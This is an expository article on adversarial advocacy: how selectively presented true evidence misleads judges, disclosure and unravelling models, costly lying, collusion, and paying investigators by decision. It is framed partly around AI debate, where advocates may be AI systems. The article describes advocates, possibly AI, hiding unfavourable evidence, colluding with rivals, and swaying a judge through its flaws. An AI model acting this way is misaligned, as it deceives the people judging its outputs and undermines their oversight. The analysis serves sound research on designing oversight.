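# Using opposed advocates to correct selectively presented evidence

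## How true but selected evidence misleads, and what silence reveals

In adversarial advocacy, parties with opposed stakes each argue for one side, and someone with no stake decides between them. Common-law courts work like this, with a prosecution and a defence. AI safety researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a judge decides who wins. The judge knows less than the parties and learns most of the facts from them, although each party gains from a particular verdict.

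An informant with a stake in the outcome can mislead without lying. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, who model how listeners guard against biased speakers, give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The report is filtered evidence, meaning true evidence that someone selected for the conclusion it supports.

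An advocate is a person or AI system whose reward rises when the judge moves towards a particular conclusion. The judge is the person, court or AI model that decides based on what the advocates present. Hard evidence is evidence that an advocate can hide but not fake, such as a certificate that the judge can check with the office that issued it. A naive judge takes the evidence at face value and infers nothing from what is missing. A sceptical judge treats an advocate's silence as a sign that the hidden evidence is unfavourable.

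### Three heads out of ten

Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. By law, the arguer can make only true statements. The box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds carry blue stamps more often than empty boxes do, so the stamp is real evidence of a diamond. Each further sign the arguer points to is also real evidence. Given enough signs to pick from, the arguer could apparently make a buyer believe anything, which cannot be right.

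Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone who never lies flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head is twice as probable with the heads-biased coin as with the tails-biased one, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is heads-biased. A naive judge considers only the three reported heads, which give odds of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, and concludes that the coin is heads-biased with a probability of about 0.89.

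In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis considers a reporter who names every head and nothing else. A judge who knows this rule can infer that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds in favor of the heads-biased coin, so seven tails divide them by 128, from 8 to 1/16. The judge therefore gives that coin a probability of about 0.06.

So the judge has to update on the reporter's choice of what to say, and on the rule behind that choice, as well as on the flips themselves. The selection never misleads a judge who knows the rule, but a judge who is unsure of it may learn very little. If the judge thinks the reporter is equally likely to have picked three flips at random or to have named all the heads, the two readings almost cancel, and three true statements leave the judge at roughly even odds. Being confidently wrong about the rule is worse. Davis imagines a coin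 that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will still produce about a hundred tails, and a reporter who mentions only those can convince a trusting listener that the coin favors tails.

Yudkowsky wrote in reply to a reader that belief in the advocate's conclusion should rise with each item and then fall sharply when the list ends. In the coin case, suppose the reporter counts off the heads without saying which flips they were. After the third head, a judge who knows the rule should put the probability at about 0.59, since more heads may be coming. When the reporter says there are no more, the probability should fall to 0.06.

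A second reporter, who gains when the judge leans towards tails, now names all seven tails. The naive judge still infers nothing from what the reporters leave out, but halves the odds seven times and arrives at 16 to 1 for the tails-biased coin. This is the correct answer, and the judge reached it without considering either reporter's motives. The correction depends on how many tails the second reporter finds. If the reporter finds only three of the seven, the naive judge ends at even odds.

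If both reporters leave out the tails, for whatever reason, the second report doesn't correct the first. The judge's odds stay at 8 to 1, or rise to 64 to 1 if the judge mistakenly counts the same three heads twice.

Courts rely on having an advocate on each side. As Yudkowsky describes the theory, two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person, and either the prosecution or the defence will have a motive to present any given piece of evidence. For a choice between two boxes, Yudkowsky considers two clever arguers almost as good as one curious inquirer. But many questions have more than two sides, and the right answer may be one that neither party is arguing for. Yudkowsky also warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss unwelcome arguments. People who already know the best case for their own side have no reason to suppose that an opponent is leaving out further facts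 that support it, and the blue stamp is still evidence.

### How a sceptical judge can force disclosure

A naive judge needs to hear from an opposing advocate, but a sceptical judge can sometimes manage with only one advocate. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2023) traces the reason to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

In a simple case, an advocate holds one piece of hard evidence, the judge knows that the advocate has it, and the advocate can show it without penalty. The evidence's value is the probability that the judge would give to the advocate's conclusion after seeing it, and this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If advocates stayed silent whatever they held, silence would carry no information and the judge would stay at the average, 0.5. But any advocate with evidence worth more than 0.5, say 0.7, would then do better to show it. Once they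 all do, silence comes only from advocates below 0.5, and a judge who understands this lowers the estimate after silence to 0.25. Advocates between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by showing their evidence, and the estimate after silence falls to 0.125. This continues until only the advocate with the worst possible evidence has nothing to gain from showing it.

Economists call this unravelling. A judge facing a single biased advocate ends up knowing everything the advocate knows. But the judge must know that the evidence exists and which way the advocate leans, and must draw the harsh conclusion from silence every time.

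In 1985 Dye relaxed the condition that the advocate certainly has evidence. In Dye's model the advocate may have none and cannot prove it, so an advocate with bad evidence can stay silent and be mistaken for one who has none. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives a general formula for what the judge should believe after silence, but the uniform case above can be solved by hand.

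Let the judge start at 1/2. Write p for the chance that the advocate has evidence, and s for the threshold below which the advocate hides it. Silence can come about in two ways. With probability 1 − p the advocate had nothing, and the judge should stay at 1/2. With probability p × s the advocate had evidence below the threshold, worth s/2 on average. Weighting the two gives:

belief after silence = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × s × s/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × s]

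An advocate whose evidence sits exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so the belief after silence must equal s. Setting the two equal and clearing the fraction leaves

p × s² + 2(1 − p) × s − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is s = √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the advocate has evidence | The advocate hides everything below | Share of silences that conceal something |
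|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

As p approaches 1, the threshold falls slowly to 0 and full unravelling returns. Even when 99 advocates in 100 have evidence, those who have it hide about the worst tenth.

The sceptical judge in this model is not fooled on average, but loses information because the judge cannot distinguish an advocate with no evidence from one hiding evidence that would put the judge's belief at 0.05. This also hurts honest advocates. At p = 0.9, when an advocate truly has nothing, the judge's belief still falls from 0.5 to 0.24. A naive judge is fooled because their belief stays at 0.5 after silence, so the advocate hides everything below 0.5. At p = 0.5, the naive judge's belief averages 0.56 across cases in which it should average 0.5. Whether a second advocate would change what the first discloses is a separate question that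 depends on the costs of disclosure and concealment.

Laboratory subjects fall somewhere between naive and sceptical when they judge selectively presented evidence. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, subjects with private information showed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many of the subjects on the receiving end were too trusting about what they had not seen, unless they got repeated feedback. In two online experiments with 626 and 555 participants, reported in *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025), participants did discount advice about money, property and medicine when a selfish speaker stood to gain from manipulating them, but this is easier than working out what a speaker left unsaid.

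### Selection that leaves no gap

Readers can be sceptical of an advocate's silence only if they notice it. An advocate who has fifty facts but room for only three can choose three favourable ones, leaving no obvious gap.

Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested this with 414 students. An urn was equally likely to be red or yellow. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one, balls marked D the reverse, and B and C fell in between. A student playing the advocate saw the colour, drew some balls and could show the judge one of them in some sessions and up to three in others. The advocate earned more the more strongly the judge believed the urn was red, while the judge earned more for accuracy. When advocates could show everything they had drawn, they hid about a third of it. When they had ten or fifty balls to choose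 from, they showed at least 95% of the number allowed, mostly choosing those that most favoured red.

The judges partly allowed for selection. Shown a single A, they put the chance of red at 0.82 on average if it was the only ball drawn, and at 0.64 if the advocate had picked it from fifty. With a fully selective advocate, the second guess should be close to 0.5, because fifty draws from the yellow urn include at least one A more than 99% of the time. The actual advocates were a little less selective. A minority would not show misleadingly good letters when the urn was yellow, so an A was still some evidence of red. Even given this restraint, judges in the sessions with one ball from fifty guessed about 10 points too high on a 100-point scale.

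Farina and colleagues found that judges made errors of similar size in response to selected evidence and to silence. Selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. The correlation between the colour of the urn and the judge's guess was 0.59 when the advocate had only three balls and could show them all, but 0.15 when the advocate chose three from fifty. Requiring advocates to show as many balls as they are allowed would do little about selection, since they do so anyway.

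Adding an opponent here removes the judge's excess optimism but doesn't help the judge tell which urn it is. With the same fifty balls and one place to present evidence, a second advocate who gains when the judge leans towards yellow will almost always have a D to show. The judge then sees an A and a D whichever urn it is, the two cancel, and even a naive judge ends up at 0.5. In theory, more room to present evidence always helps the judge. In the experiment, going from one place to three made a large difference with ten balls and no significant difference with fifty.

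Large datasets raise the same difficulty. Gao observes that it is easier to verify that submitted data are real than that they are complete. A reporter who flips the tails-biased coin thirty times might get ten heads and twenty tails. The reporter can then drop fifteen tails and submit ten heads and five tails, which is what fifteen flips of the heads-biased coin would tend to produce. A judge who knows there were thirty flips will ask for the rest, but one who does not know cannot tell this reporter from an honest one who had only fifteen, and the resulting doubt hurts the honest reporter. In Gao's model, the advocates who benefit are those with a lot of data and a weak case.

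### Why correcting for the filter is hard

The AI alignment researcher Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that working out an advocate's rule for selecting evidence and correcting for it can be impossible for any judge with finite computing power, even when the rule is simple.

Demski claims that no listener who hears a series of statements can have all four of these reasonable-looking properties. First, the listener gives some probability to the speaker's working through any list of statements that a computer program could generate. Second, the listener trusts the speaker never to state a falsehood, though the speaker may leave things out. Third, the listener never gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to more than one. Fourth, a computer could calculate the listener's probabilities.

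If a speaker recites the theorems of arithmetic one after another, the listener eventually becomes more than 50% confident that the speaker is doing this, and so expects every theorem to come up sooner or later. Because the listener trusts the speaker, the listener must already give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those not yet recited. Any statement that arithmetic refutes must then get a probability below 50%. A program that calculated these probabilities could therefore separate the theorems from the refuted statements, which logicians have long known no program can do.

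This is an informal argument about an extreme case. No court has to listen to a recital of theorems, and the speaker in the proof need not have any stake in what the listener believes. The difficulty comes from having to believe today whatever a trusted speaker will say tomorrow. Still, the argument counts against treating the correction as routine. An actual judge has only a rough idea of how the advocate selects evidence ("names all the heads"), and if that idea is wrong, the judge can end up at 0.89 instead of 0.06. An opponent who names the tails helps because the judge then needs to know much less about the advocates.

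### Shared silence, collusion and tampering

All of this depends on the opponent bringing up what the first advocate left out. Sometimes neither advocate has a reason to mention a fact, so both leave it out. For example, two drug companies disputing whose product works better may both prefer not to mention a side effect that their products share, even if they never agreed to keep quiet about it.

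Davis focuses mainly on silences of this kind and shows that they can arise without bad actors. In Davis's parable, the Green faction controls a town where a third of all facts favour the Greens, a third favour the rival Blues and a third favour nobody. Residents who report more than one blue fact for every three green ones face social punishment. Davis takes nine relevant facts, three of each kind, and scores the town's decisions by how evenly people discuss them. The score is 3.17 if people discuss all nine equally and 2.58 if nobody mentions the blue facts. If each careful resident risks mentioning one blue fact, and different residents choose different ones, the score recovers to 3.03. Davis acknowledges making up the assumptions to keep the arithmetic easy. Davis suggests that people announce what they are leaving out wherever they safely can, because listeners who know how the facts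 were filtered can correct for it.

Collusion is coordination among advocates, or between an advocate and the decision maker, that defeats the purpose of the rewards. For example, the advocate for heads might pay the advocate for tails to leave the tails out. To the judge this looks like shared silence, but it calls for a different response. The reward for naming tails was adequate until the other advocate outbid it, so raising the reward or keeping the advocates apart may help. The drug companies never had a reward for mentioning the side effect, so in that case the judge needs to hear from someone with a different stake, such as a patients' group.

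Tampering means faking, altering or destroying evidence, or exploiting flaws in the judge, instead of arguing from the evidence. A reporter tampers by calling the fifth flip heads when it landed tails, or by burning the record of the flips. The reasoning about silence and unravelling assumes hard evidence, so it doesn't protect the judge against a forged flip. An opponent with a separate record may still expose the forgery. Protecting the judge is harder when an advocate has learned to sway them in some other way, such as with long, confident answers, because the verdict can then be wrong even if every flip on the record is genuine.

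## Two opposed parties who can hide evidence but not fake it

The usual argument for hearing both sides is that each advocate will show whatever the other hides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that, for hard evidence, whether this is true depends on the judge and on how far the parties' interests conflict.

A sceptical judge who knows what evidence exists and which way each party leans may not need competition, because unravelling already forces a lone advocate to disclose. Adding a competitor is generally not enough for a judge who is naive or doesn't know what to ask for. It can be enough if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. The judge may then need no scepticism or prior knowledge. In other settings, Milgrom and Roberts found that a judge needs both competing advocates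 and scepticism.

In *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), the condition on interests is that at least one party wants the judge to know the facts, whatever they turn out to be. Full disclosure is then the only equilibrium, the only outcome in which no party could gain by changing what it shows.

### Why one willing party is enough

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. Both have the same documents from a surveyor, which prove that the repair will cost £40,000. The homeowner wants a high award and the builder a low one.

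The homeowner shows only the pages on the worst damage, and a naive judge is about to award £70,000. The builder would rather pay £40,000, so the builder produces the full set. If the builder had spoken first and talked the judge down to £20,000, the homeowner would have produced the full set. Any award other than £40,000 gives one of them a reason to show everything, so no other award can stand. The judge doesn't need to consider what is missing, or even know that the surveyor's documents exist.

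The argument assumes that both parties have the documents and can show them at no cost, that the judge understands the documents once they are shown, and that one party always wants more where the other wants less.

Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, studied advocates who speak in turn and can prove only some of their claims. They found that a judge who knows that the advocates want conflicting things needs surprisingly little proof. For example, suppose the builder cannot prove that the repair costs £40,000 but can disprove any higher figure. The judge could ask the homeowner for a figure and award it unless the builder disproves it, in which case the homeowner gets nothing. The homeowner then does best to ask for £40,000.

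### Rivals who both prefer silence

Two parties can compete fiercely and still have no reason to reveal anything. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, while the other half buy it only if its chance of working well for them is above 50%. Before knowing the results, each company decides whether to publish information that would tell every patient how well its drug will work for them.

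| | Company B stays silent | Company B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A publishes | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

If only A publishes, A sells to the 20% of patients for whom its drug works well. The other 80% learn that it doesn't work well for them, and those who always buy something go to B. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so neither publishes. If both published, each would sell to 34% of patients instead of 25%, so in this market collusion would leave patients better informed.

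The result changes if each company can also publish information about the other's drug. Each then gains by exposing its rival, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. The roof dispute has this feature, since each party holds documents that damage the other's case. Two companies whose drugs share a side effect may not have this option, because proving that the rival's drug causes the side effect may prove the same about their own. Rivalry between advocates is therefore not enough for a judge to rely on them. For each fact that matters, at least one advocate must both have the evidence and gain from showing it.

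### When each side has its own evidence

In most disputes, each party has its own witnesses and records, and the judge can't be sure that either has anything useful. Kartik and colleagues model this situation with two advocates who try to move a sceptical judge's belief in some claim, either in the same direction or in opposite ones. Each advocate may have a piece of hard evidence. If we already knew whether the claim was true, learning what one has wouldn't help us predict what the other has. The advocates decide at the same time whether to show their evidence.

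If showing and hiding evidence are both free, adding a second advocate doesn't change what the first discloses. In the previous section's example, an advocate has evidence half the time and hides anything worth less than 0.41. That threshold stays the same when there is an opponent. The judge does better with two advocates, but only because there are two sources of evidence.

The analysis changes when disclosing evidence has a downside, such as lawyers' fees or the loss of a trade secret, or when concealing it does. For example, US regulators fined Honda $70 million in 2015 for failing to report death and injury claims. How an advocate expects someone else's evidence to affect the judge helps explain why the analysis changes.

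Suppose an advocate has evidence that makes the claim 70% likely, while the judge, who hasn't seen it, puts the chance at 50%. Another source is about to report, and its reports are correct 80% of the time. If the report supports the claim, the judge will move to 80%, and otherwise to 20%. The judge thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and so expects to stay at 50% on average. But the advocate, starting from 70%, sees a 62% chance of a supportive report, and therefore expects the judge to end up at 57% on average. If the report were certain to be correct, the advocate would expect the judge to end up at 70% on average. In general, people expect new evidence to move others towards their own beliefs, and they expect more informative evidence to move others further.

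This matters only if the advocate and the judge disagree after the advocate stays silent. When messages are free, an advocate exactly at the threshold has a private belief of 0.41, which is also the judge's belief after silence, so there is no gap for an opponent's evidence to close. When messages are costly, there is a gap. The table applies the model to the same uniform case, with a cost of 0.1 on a scale where moving the judge from 0 to 1 is worth 1, and with an opponent in the same position on the other side.

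| | Threshold when alone | Judge's belief after silence, when alone | Threshold with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing and hiding are free | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Showing evidence costs 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Hiding evidence costs 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

With a disclosure cost of 0.1, a lone advocate at the threshold believes 0.52 and could raise the judge's belief from 0.42 to 0.52 by disclosing, which just covers the cost. Once there is an opponent, the advocate expects the judge's belief to rise part of the way even if the advocate stays silent. Although the opponent wants to lower the judge's belief, an opponent who shows nothing gives the judge some reason to think there was nothing damaging to show. The advocate therefore gains less from disclosing, and discloses less.

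A penalty for concealment reverses the gap between the advocate's belief and the judge's. At the threshold, the advocate's belief is only 0.32, while the judge's is 0.42 if the advocate hides the evidence. An opponent's evidence will probably lower the judge's belief, so hiding becomes less worthwhile and the advocate discloses more. Kartik and colleagues show that the direction of these effects depends on whether concealing or disclosing is penalized, not on whether the two advocates are opponents or allies.

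The shifts in the table are small, but when evidence comes in a few distinct types, a small change in incentives can stop advocates from showing one type at all. In an example from Kartik and colleagues, the claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each advocate has evidence 80% of the time. That evidence is conclusive in 30% of cases, and otherwise points the right way with a probability of 0.7. An advocate's payoff is the probability the judge assigns to their side, and showing evidence lowers it by 0.36. In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, a lone advocate shows both weak and conclusive favourable evidence, because showing weak evidence yields 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34, while silence yields 0.31. If an opponent joined and both followed this rule, an advocate with weak evidence would get about 0.38 on average by staying silent, which is more than the 0.34 from showing it. So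 both stop showing weak evidence, and the judge sees only conclusive evidence.

In an example that Kartik and colleagues built to show that a second, opposed advocate can hurt, the judge does slightly worse with two advocates than with one. The average squared error of the judge's estimate rises from 0.1864 to 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a judge who hears nothing. With other numbers, the second advocate helps. If the cost of disclosure rises from 0.36 to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the judge does as well as with a single advocate, so lowering this cost can make decisions worse.

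The same reasoning applies if the second source is not an advocate. A judge who can gather a limited amount of independent information may do better by promising not to, if the promise persuades a party facing high costs to show more evidence.

#### When both may hold the same document

In the roof dispute, both parties were certain to have the same evidence. Kartik and colleagues also consider a single document that each advocate may or may not have seen. Even with no costs, two opposed advocates then each disclose less than they would alone. If neither shows anything, the opponent may be the one hiding the document, so the judge is less suspicious of the first advocate. In the uniform case, if each advocate has a 50% chance of seeing the document, the first advocate's threshold for disclosing it rises from 0.41 to 0.5.

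A judge who wants an accurate estimate still gains in that case, because the opponent will show documents worth less than 0.5. But for some other decisions, the judge would rather hear from either advocate alone. Two advocates on the same side would each disclose more than they would alone, since silence from both looks more suspicious than silence from one. The argument about the roof therefore depends both on the parties having opposed interests and on each being certain to have the documents.

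### A judge who averages whatever is on display

The judge in Kartik and colleagues' model is always sceptical. In *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, Cao and Sun (2026) study a naive judge who averages the evidence shown, and ask how an institution should divide the judge's attention between two opposed advocates. In their example, two research organisations own studies of a policy and can withhold any result, but the panel presenting the studies decides in advance how prominent each will be.

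In their example, each organisation has a large pool of studies. A fifth of the studies give a value of 9 and the rest give 4, so the average is 5. One organisation wants the judge to settle on a high number, and the other wants a low one. If each gets half the display and fills it as it likes, the first shows only 9s, the second shows only 4s, and the judge averages them to get 6.5. As with the fifty balls in Farina and colleagues' urn experiment, the rarity of favourable evidence doesn't affect the result, provided there is enough of it to fill the space.

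The remedy is to give each study its own share of the display before anyone knows its result. If the owner withholds the study, that share expires. Both organisations start with equal allotments. The one that wants a high number still shows only its 9s, but these now fill just a fifth of its allotment. The other shows its 4s, which fill four-fifths. The resulting display is 20% nines and 80% fours, so the average is 5.

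A study raises the average if its result is above the current average and lowers it if below. One organisation therefore shows all its results above the judge's eventual decision, and the other shows all its results below it. When the two organisations hold equally many studies with similar results, the judge sees about half of the high results and half of the low ones, which together resemble a random half of all the evidence. This happens even though neither organisation intends to provide a fair sample, and the judge doesn't have to know that they are selecting.

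Cao and Sun prove that, for any finite pools of evidence that both advocates know, every equilibrium leads to the same decision. When the pools are large and drawn from the same distribution, giving each advocate an equal share of the judge's attention leads to the correct decision, even if the distribution is lopsided. If the pools come from different distributions, the right division of attention can depend on the answer the judge is trying to find, and a division fixed in advance will be wrong in some cases.

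The expiry rule is essential because if organisations can move all their unused space to other studies, each shows only its most extreme results. If the range of possible values is fixed, the judge's decision then depends only on the ends of that range and the division of space, not on the truth. The judge would do at least as well by ignoring the evidence and guessing the average answer. Letting organisations move even a small part of the space can cause errors that no fixed division will fully correct.

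Even when the rule works, selection makes the judge's estimate less precise. In the example with 9s and 4s, their formula gives a variance about 36% higher than under full disclosure, because half the evidence stays hidden. To enforce the rule, someone has to register the studies beforehand and stop owners from splitting one result into several entries or swapping in a better study. Cao and Sun's panel is hypothetical, and their results are theoretical, so we don't yet know how real advocates would respond.

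### When advocates can distort the evidence at a price

So far we have assumed that advocates cannot lie. The simplest way to allow for tampering is to let them misreport but penalize bigger distortions more. The penalty might be the effort of doctoring a record or damage to the advocate's reputation. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) compares the two extremes. Two opposed and fully informed advocates lead the judge to the right decision every time if misreporting is impossible, but if it carries no penalty, no equilibrium gives the judge enough information to decide correctly in every case.

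*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) analyzes the intermediate case, in which the parties can lie but are penalized for it. A single number represents the facts, and the judge should rule for Ann if it is above zero and for Ben if it is below. Ann and Ben both know the true number, and each reports a number to the judge. Winning adds 1 to a party's payoff, and a false report subtracts its distance from the truth. When one report is positive and the other negative, the judge rules according to their average.

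If the true value is 0.6, Ben would have to report less than −0.6 to win against an honest Ann. He would be distorting the value by more than 1.2 for a prize worth 1, so he tells the truth, and Ann has no need to exaggerate. The same reasoning applies to any value above 0.5 or below −0.5, so the judge gets clear cases right even though both advocates are free to lie.

When the true value is 0.25, Ben can win against an honest Ann by reporting slightly less than −0.25, which costs him about 0.5. Ann can prevent this by exaggerating too. But if she always exaggerated enough to make lying pointless for Ben, he would stop. She could then save money by being honest, which would give him a reason to lie again. No fixed pair of reports is stable, so both vary their reports unpredictably. Each tells the truth half the time. Otherwise, Ann reports a number between 0.25 and 0.75, and Ben reports one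 between −0.75 and −0.25. The judge sides with whoever makes the more extreme claim and rules for the wrong party 37.5% of the time.

In this example, the chance of a wrong ruling when the true value is x is (1 − 4x²)/2 for any x between −0.5 and 0.5. The chance is 48% when x is 0.1 and 18% when x is 0.4. Doubling the cost of lying would halve the range in which mistakes happen.

There are also equilibria in which the judge never errs. In one, Ann must report at least 1 to win, and does so whenever the true value is between 0 and 1. If the true value were below 0, Ann would lose more by reporting 1 than she would gain by winning, so the judge can trust that report. But for this equilibrium to hold, the judge would have to rule for Ben if he and Ann both honestly reported 0.5, even though Ben's own report favors Ann. Vaccari shows that no such error-free equilibrium survives if there is a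 slight chance that the judge misreads a report.

#### Whether the second advocate helps

An opponent can expose Ann's exaggerations but also exaggerates. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares the judge's decisions after hearing one such advocate and after hearing two.

When only Ann reports, how often the judge errs depends largely on how sceptical the judge is. An undemanding judge will rule for Ann on a report of 0.5, so Ann reports 0.5 whenever the true value is between −0.5 and 0.5 and wins every time. If values near zero are equally likely on either side, half of those rulings are wrong. With Ben present, the share of wrong rulings over the same range falls to a third. But a very sceptical judge could avoid all mistakes by requiring Ann to report at least 1, and would do worse by letting Ben speak.

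So the comparison depends on which kind of judge is assumed. Sanesi and Vaccari use the same rule in both settings to choose between the possible outcomes. Roughly, if a report comes up often, the judge should not treat it more favourably than the reports just next to it. This rules out the very sceptical judge and selects the least informative outcome for a lone advocate. They acknowledge that the rule is an assumption that doesn't follow from correct probabilistic reasoning alone, and their case for competition depends on it.

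Given that assumption, an opponent improves the judge's decisions when the two advocates are mirror images of each other, and more generally when the opponent has enough to lose by lying. As the opponent has more to lose, its distortions disappear, while the threat of contradiction still restrains the first advocate. A court or regulator that wants to add a second advocate therefore has good reason to choose one with a lot to lose if caught lying.

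A decision that is better for the judge may not be better for everyone. A lone advocate may talk the judge into a choice that harms the judge slightly but benefits the parties a great deal, and Sanesi and Vaccari find cases in which this raises total welfare even after counting the cost of the lies. This doesn't matter to a court whose task is to find the facts, but it could matter to a regulator weighing the interests of the companies it hears from.

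With three or more advocates who all know the truth, honest reporting can be an equilibrium, because the judge can spot a lone liar by comparing the reports. But Vaccari proves that this equilibrium fails once advocates can talk to each other beforehand. Two advocates on the same side can agree to tell the same lie, and since both gain from it, neither needs a contract or a bribe to keep to the agreement.

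## Paying investigators by the decision, and what collusion does to the scheme

In the roof dispute, the homeowner and the builder already had the surveyor's documents, and the judge worried only about whether they would show them. But someone had to pay the surveyor. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that the difficulty of getting people to look for evidence is itself a reason to use advocates. A judge who wants the facts on two opposing causes may do better to hire an investigator for each cause than one impartial investigator for both, even if no investigator would ever hide evidence.

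### Why one investigator is reluctant to look for both sides

Tirole (1993) explains the argument with a small example in *The Internal Organization of Government*. A government can shift its energy policy towards nuclear power, shift it towards coal, or leave it alone. One fact might favour nuclear power and another might favour coal. To look for either fact, an investigator must put in effort worth K, and the search succeeds with probability x. If the government sees evidence for only one of the two shifts, it makes that shift. If it sees evidence for both or for neither, it keeps its current policy.

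Suppose the government pays the investigator a prize w whenever it changes its policy, in either direction, and nothing when it doesn't. An investigator who looks only for the nuclear fact expects to gain

x × w − K

An investigator who looks for both facts wins the prize only by finding exactly one of them, and expects to gain

2x(1 − x) × w − 2K

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the extra search is worthwhile only if

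x(1 − 2x) × w ≥ K

Searching for the coal fact wins the prize with probability x(1 − x), when that search succeeds and the nuclear search fails, but loses it with probability x², when both searches succeed, because the two facts then cancel and the government keeps its current policy.

If x is 0.3, the prize must be at least K ÷ (0.3 × 0.4), or about 8.3K. The investigator wins it 42% of the time and earns 3.5K on average for work that costs 2K, a surplus of 1.5K. The government can't reduce this surplus, because with a smaller prize the investigator would look for one fact and stop.

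Now suppose the government hires two advocates. One looks for the nuclear fact and wins a prize only if policy moves towards nuclear power, and the other does the same for coal. Each wins by finding evidence when the other finds none, so each is willing to search if

x(1 − x) × w ≥ K

When x is 0.3, a prize of about 4.8K is enough. Each advocate wins it 21% of the time, so the expected prize just covers the cost of searching. The government gets the same evidence for 2K on average instead of 3.5K.

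| Chance that a search succeeds | Prize each advocate needs | Prize one investigator needs | One investigator's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1K | 12.5K | 0.25K |
| 0.3 | 4.8K | 8.3K | 1.5K |
| 0.4 | 4.2K | 12.5K | 4K |
| 0.5 or more | 4K at 0.5 | no prize works | – |

When evidence is rare, a single investigator costs little more than two advocates, because the investigator seldom finds evidence for both sides. As searches become more reliable, the surplus grows without limit. Once x reaches 1/2, finding the coal fact is at least as likely to lose the investigator the prize as to win it, so no prize will make one investigator look for both facts. Offering different prizes for the two policies doesn't help. Paying for the status quo doesn't help either, since an investigator can get the status quo by doing nothing.

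All this depends on the government paying according to its decision. If it could pay for evidence directly, it could promise about 3.3K for each fact found, and one investigator would do as well as two. Tirole thinks such payments are often impractical because it is hard to describe in advance what would count as good evidence. Instead, clients pay lawyers according to whether they win the case and how much the court awards, and people often judge ministers by what they obtained for their department. Tirole admits to overstating how much rewards depend on the decision. Those close to a decision remember who made a good case, and that can help an advocate's career even when the decision goes the other way. The more this happens, the smaller the advantage of having two advocates.

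### When investigators can hide what they find

So far, investigators have had to show everything they find. A single investigator who finds both facts would much rather hide one, because showing either fact alone earns the prize, while showing both earns nothing.

Tirole points out that this temptation has a use. If the investigator can throw evidence away, a second find can no longer spoil the first, and a prize of K ÷ [x(1 − x)], the same as for an advocate, is enough to make one person look for both facts. When x is above 1/2, the government therefore gets more searching by letting the investigator hide evidence, but the evidence it receives is filtered. With x at 0.6, for example, in 43% of the cases where the investigator presents a fact for one policy, they have also found and hidden a fact for the other. A government that takes the report at face value will wrongly change its policy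 in all of those cases.

Advocates have less to hide in this example than in real searches because each looks for only one kind of fact. Real searches also turn up facts nobody was looking for. An environment ministry may learn that pollution is expensive to curb, and an energy ministry may learn that nuclear power will be expensive. Suppose the advocate for coal finds the fact that favours nuclear power and keeps quiet, while the advocate for nuclear power finds nothing. The government sees no evidence and does nothing, although the hidden evidence supports a change. Tirole expects competing advocates to err towards the status quo in this way, and a single investigator to err towards change in order to look busy. Tirole sketches these results but doesn't derive them in full.

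In *Optimal Duplication of Effort in Advocacy Systems*, Palumbo is more hopeful about opposed advocates. Building on Dewatripont and Tirole, Palumbo finds that they monitor each other, which leaves them less scope to manipulate the evidence. In that model, this monitoring works better than penalties for anyone caught manipulating. In another paper, Palumbo considers restricting the judge's freedom to decide, which makes it possible to rely on an unbiased investigator who reports truthfully. The restriction makes decisions more rigid, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how likely a search is to find anything.

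### Hiring people who already care about the result

Tirole's advocates are partisan only because of how the government pays them. A judge could instead hire people who already want their side to win. *Partisan Advocates* (Kim, 2014) finds that such people cost less than impartial agents, particularly when each works for one side. The energy example suggests one reason. If the advocate for coal would value a coal policy at 2K even if unpaid, the advocate will still search when the prize falls from 4.8K to 2.8K.

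Caring about the outcome can also weaken the motive to investigate. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, describes an agency that sets the strictness of a regulation and wants it to match the level of risk, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100. The agency's payoff is 100 minus the gap between the two. Left alone and uninformed, it would choose 50 and expect a payoff of 75. If it learned the true risk, it would get 100, so research is worth 25 to it. If a legislature instead reviews the agency's evidence and always sets the strictness 10 points below the expected risk, the agency expects 74 without research and 90 with it. Research is then worth only 16, because the agency's findings let the legislature more precisely impose a policy that the agency dislikes.

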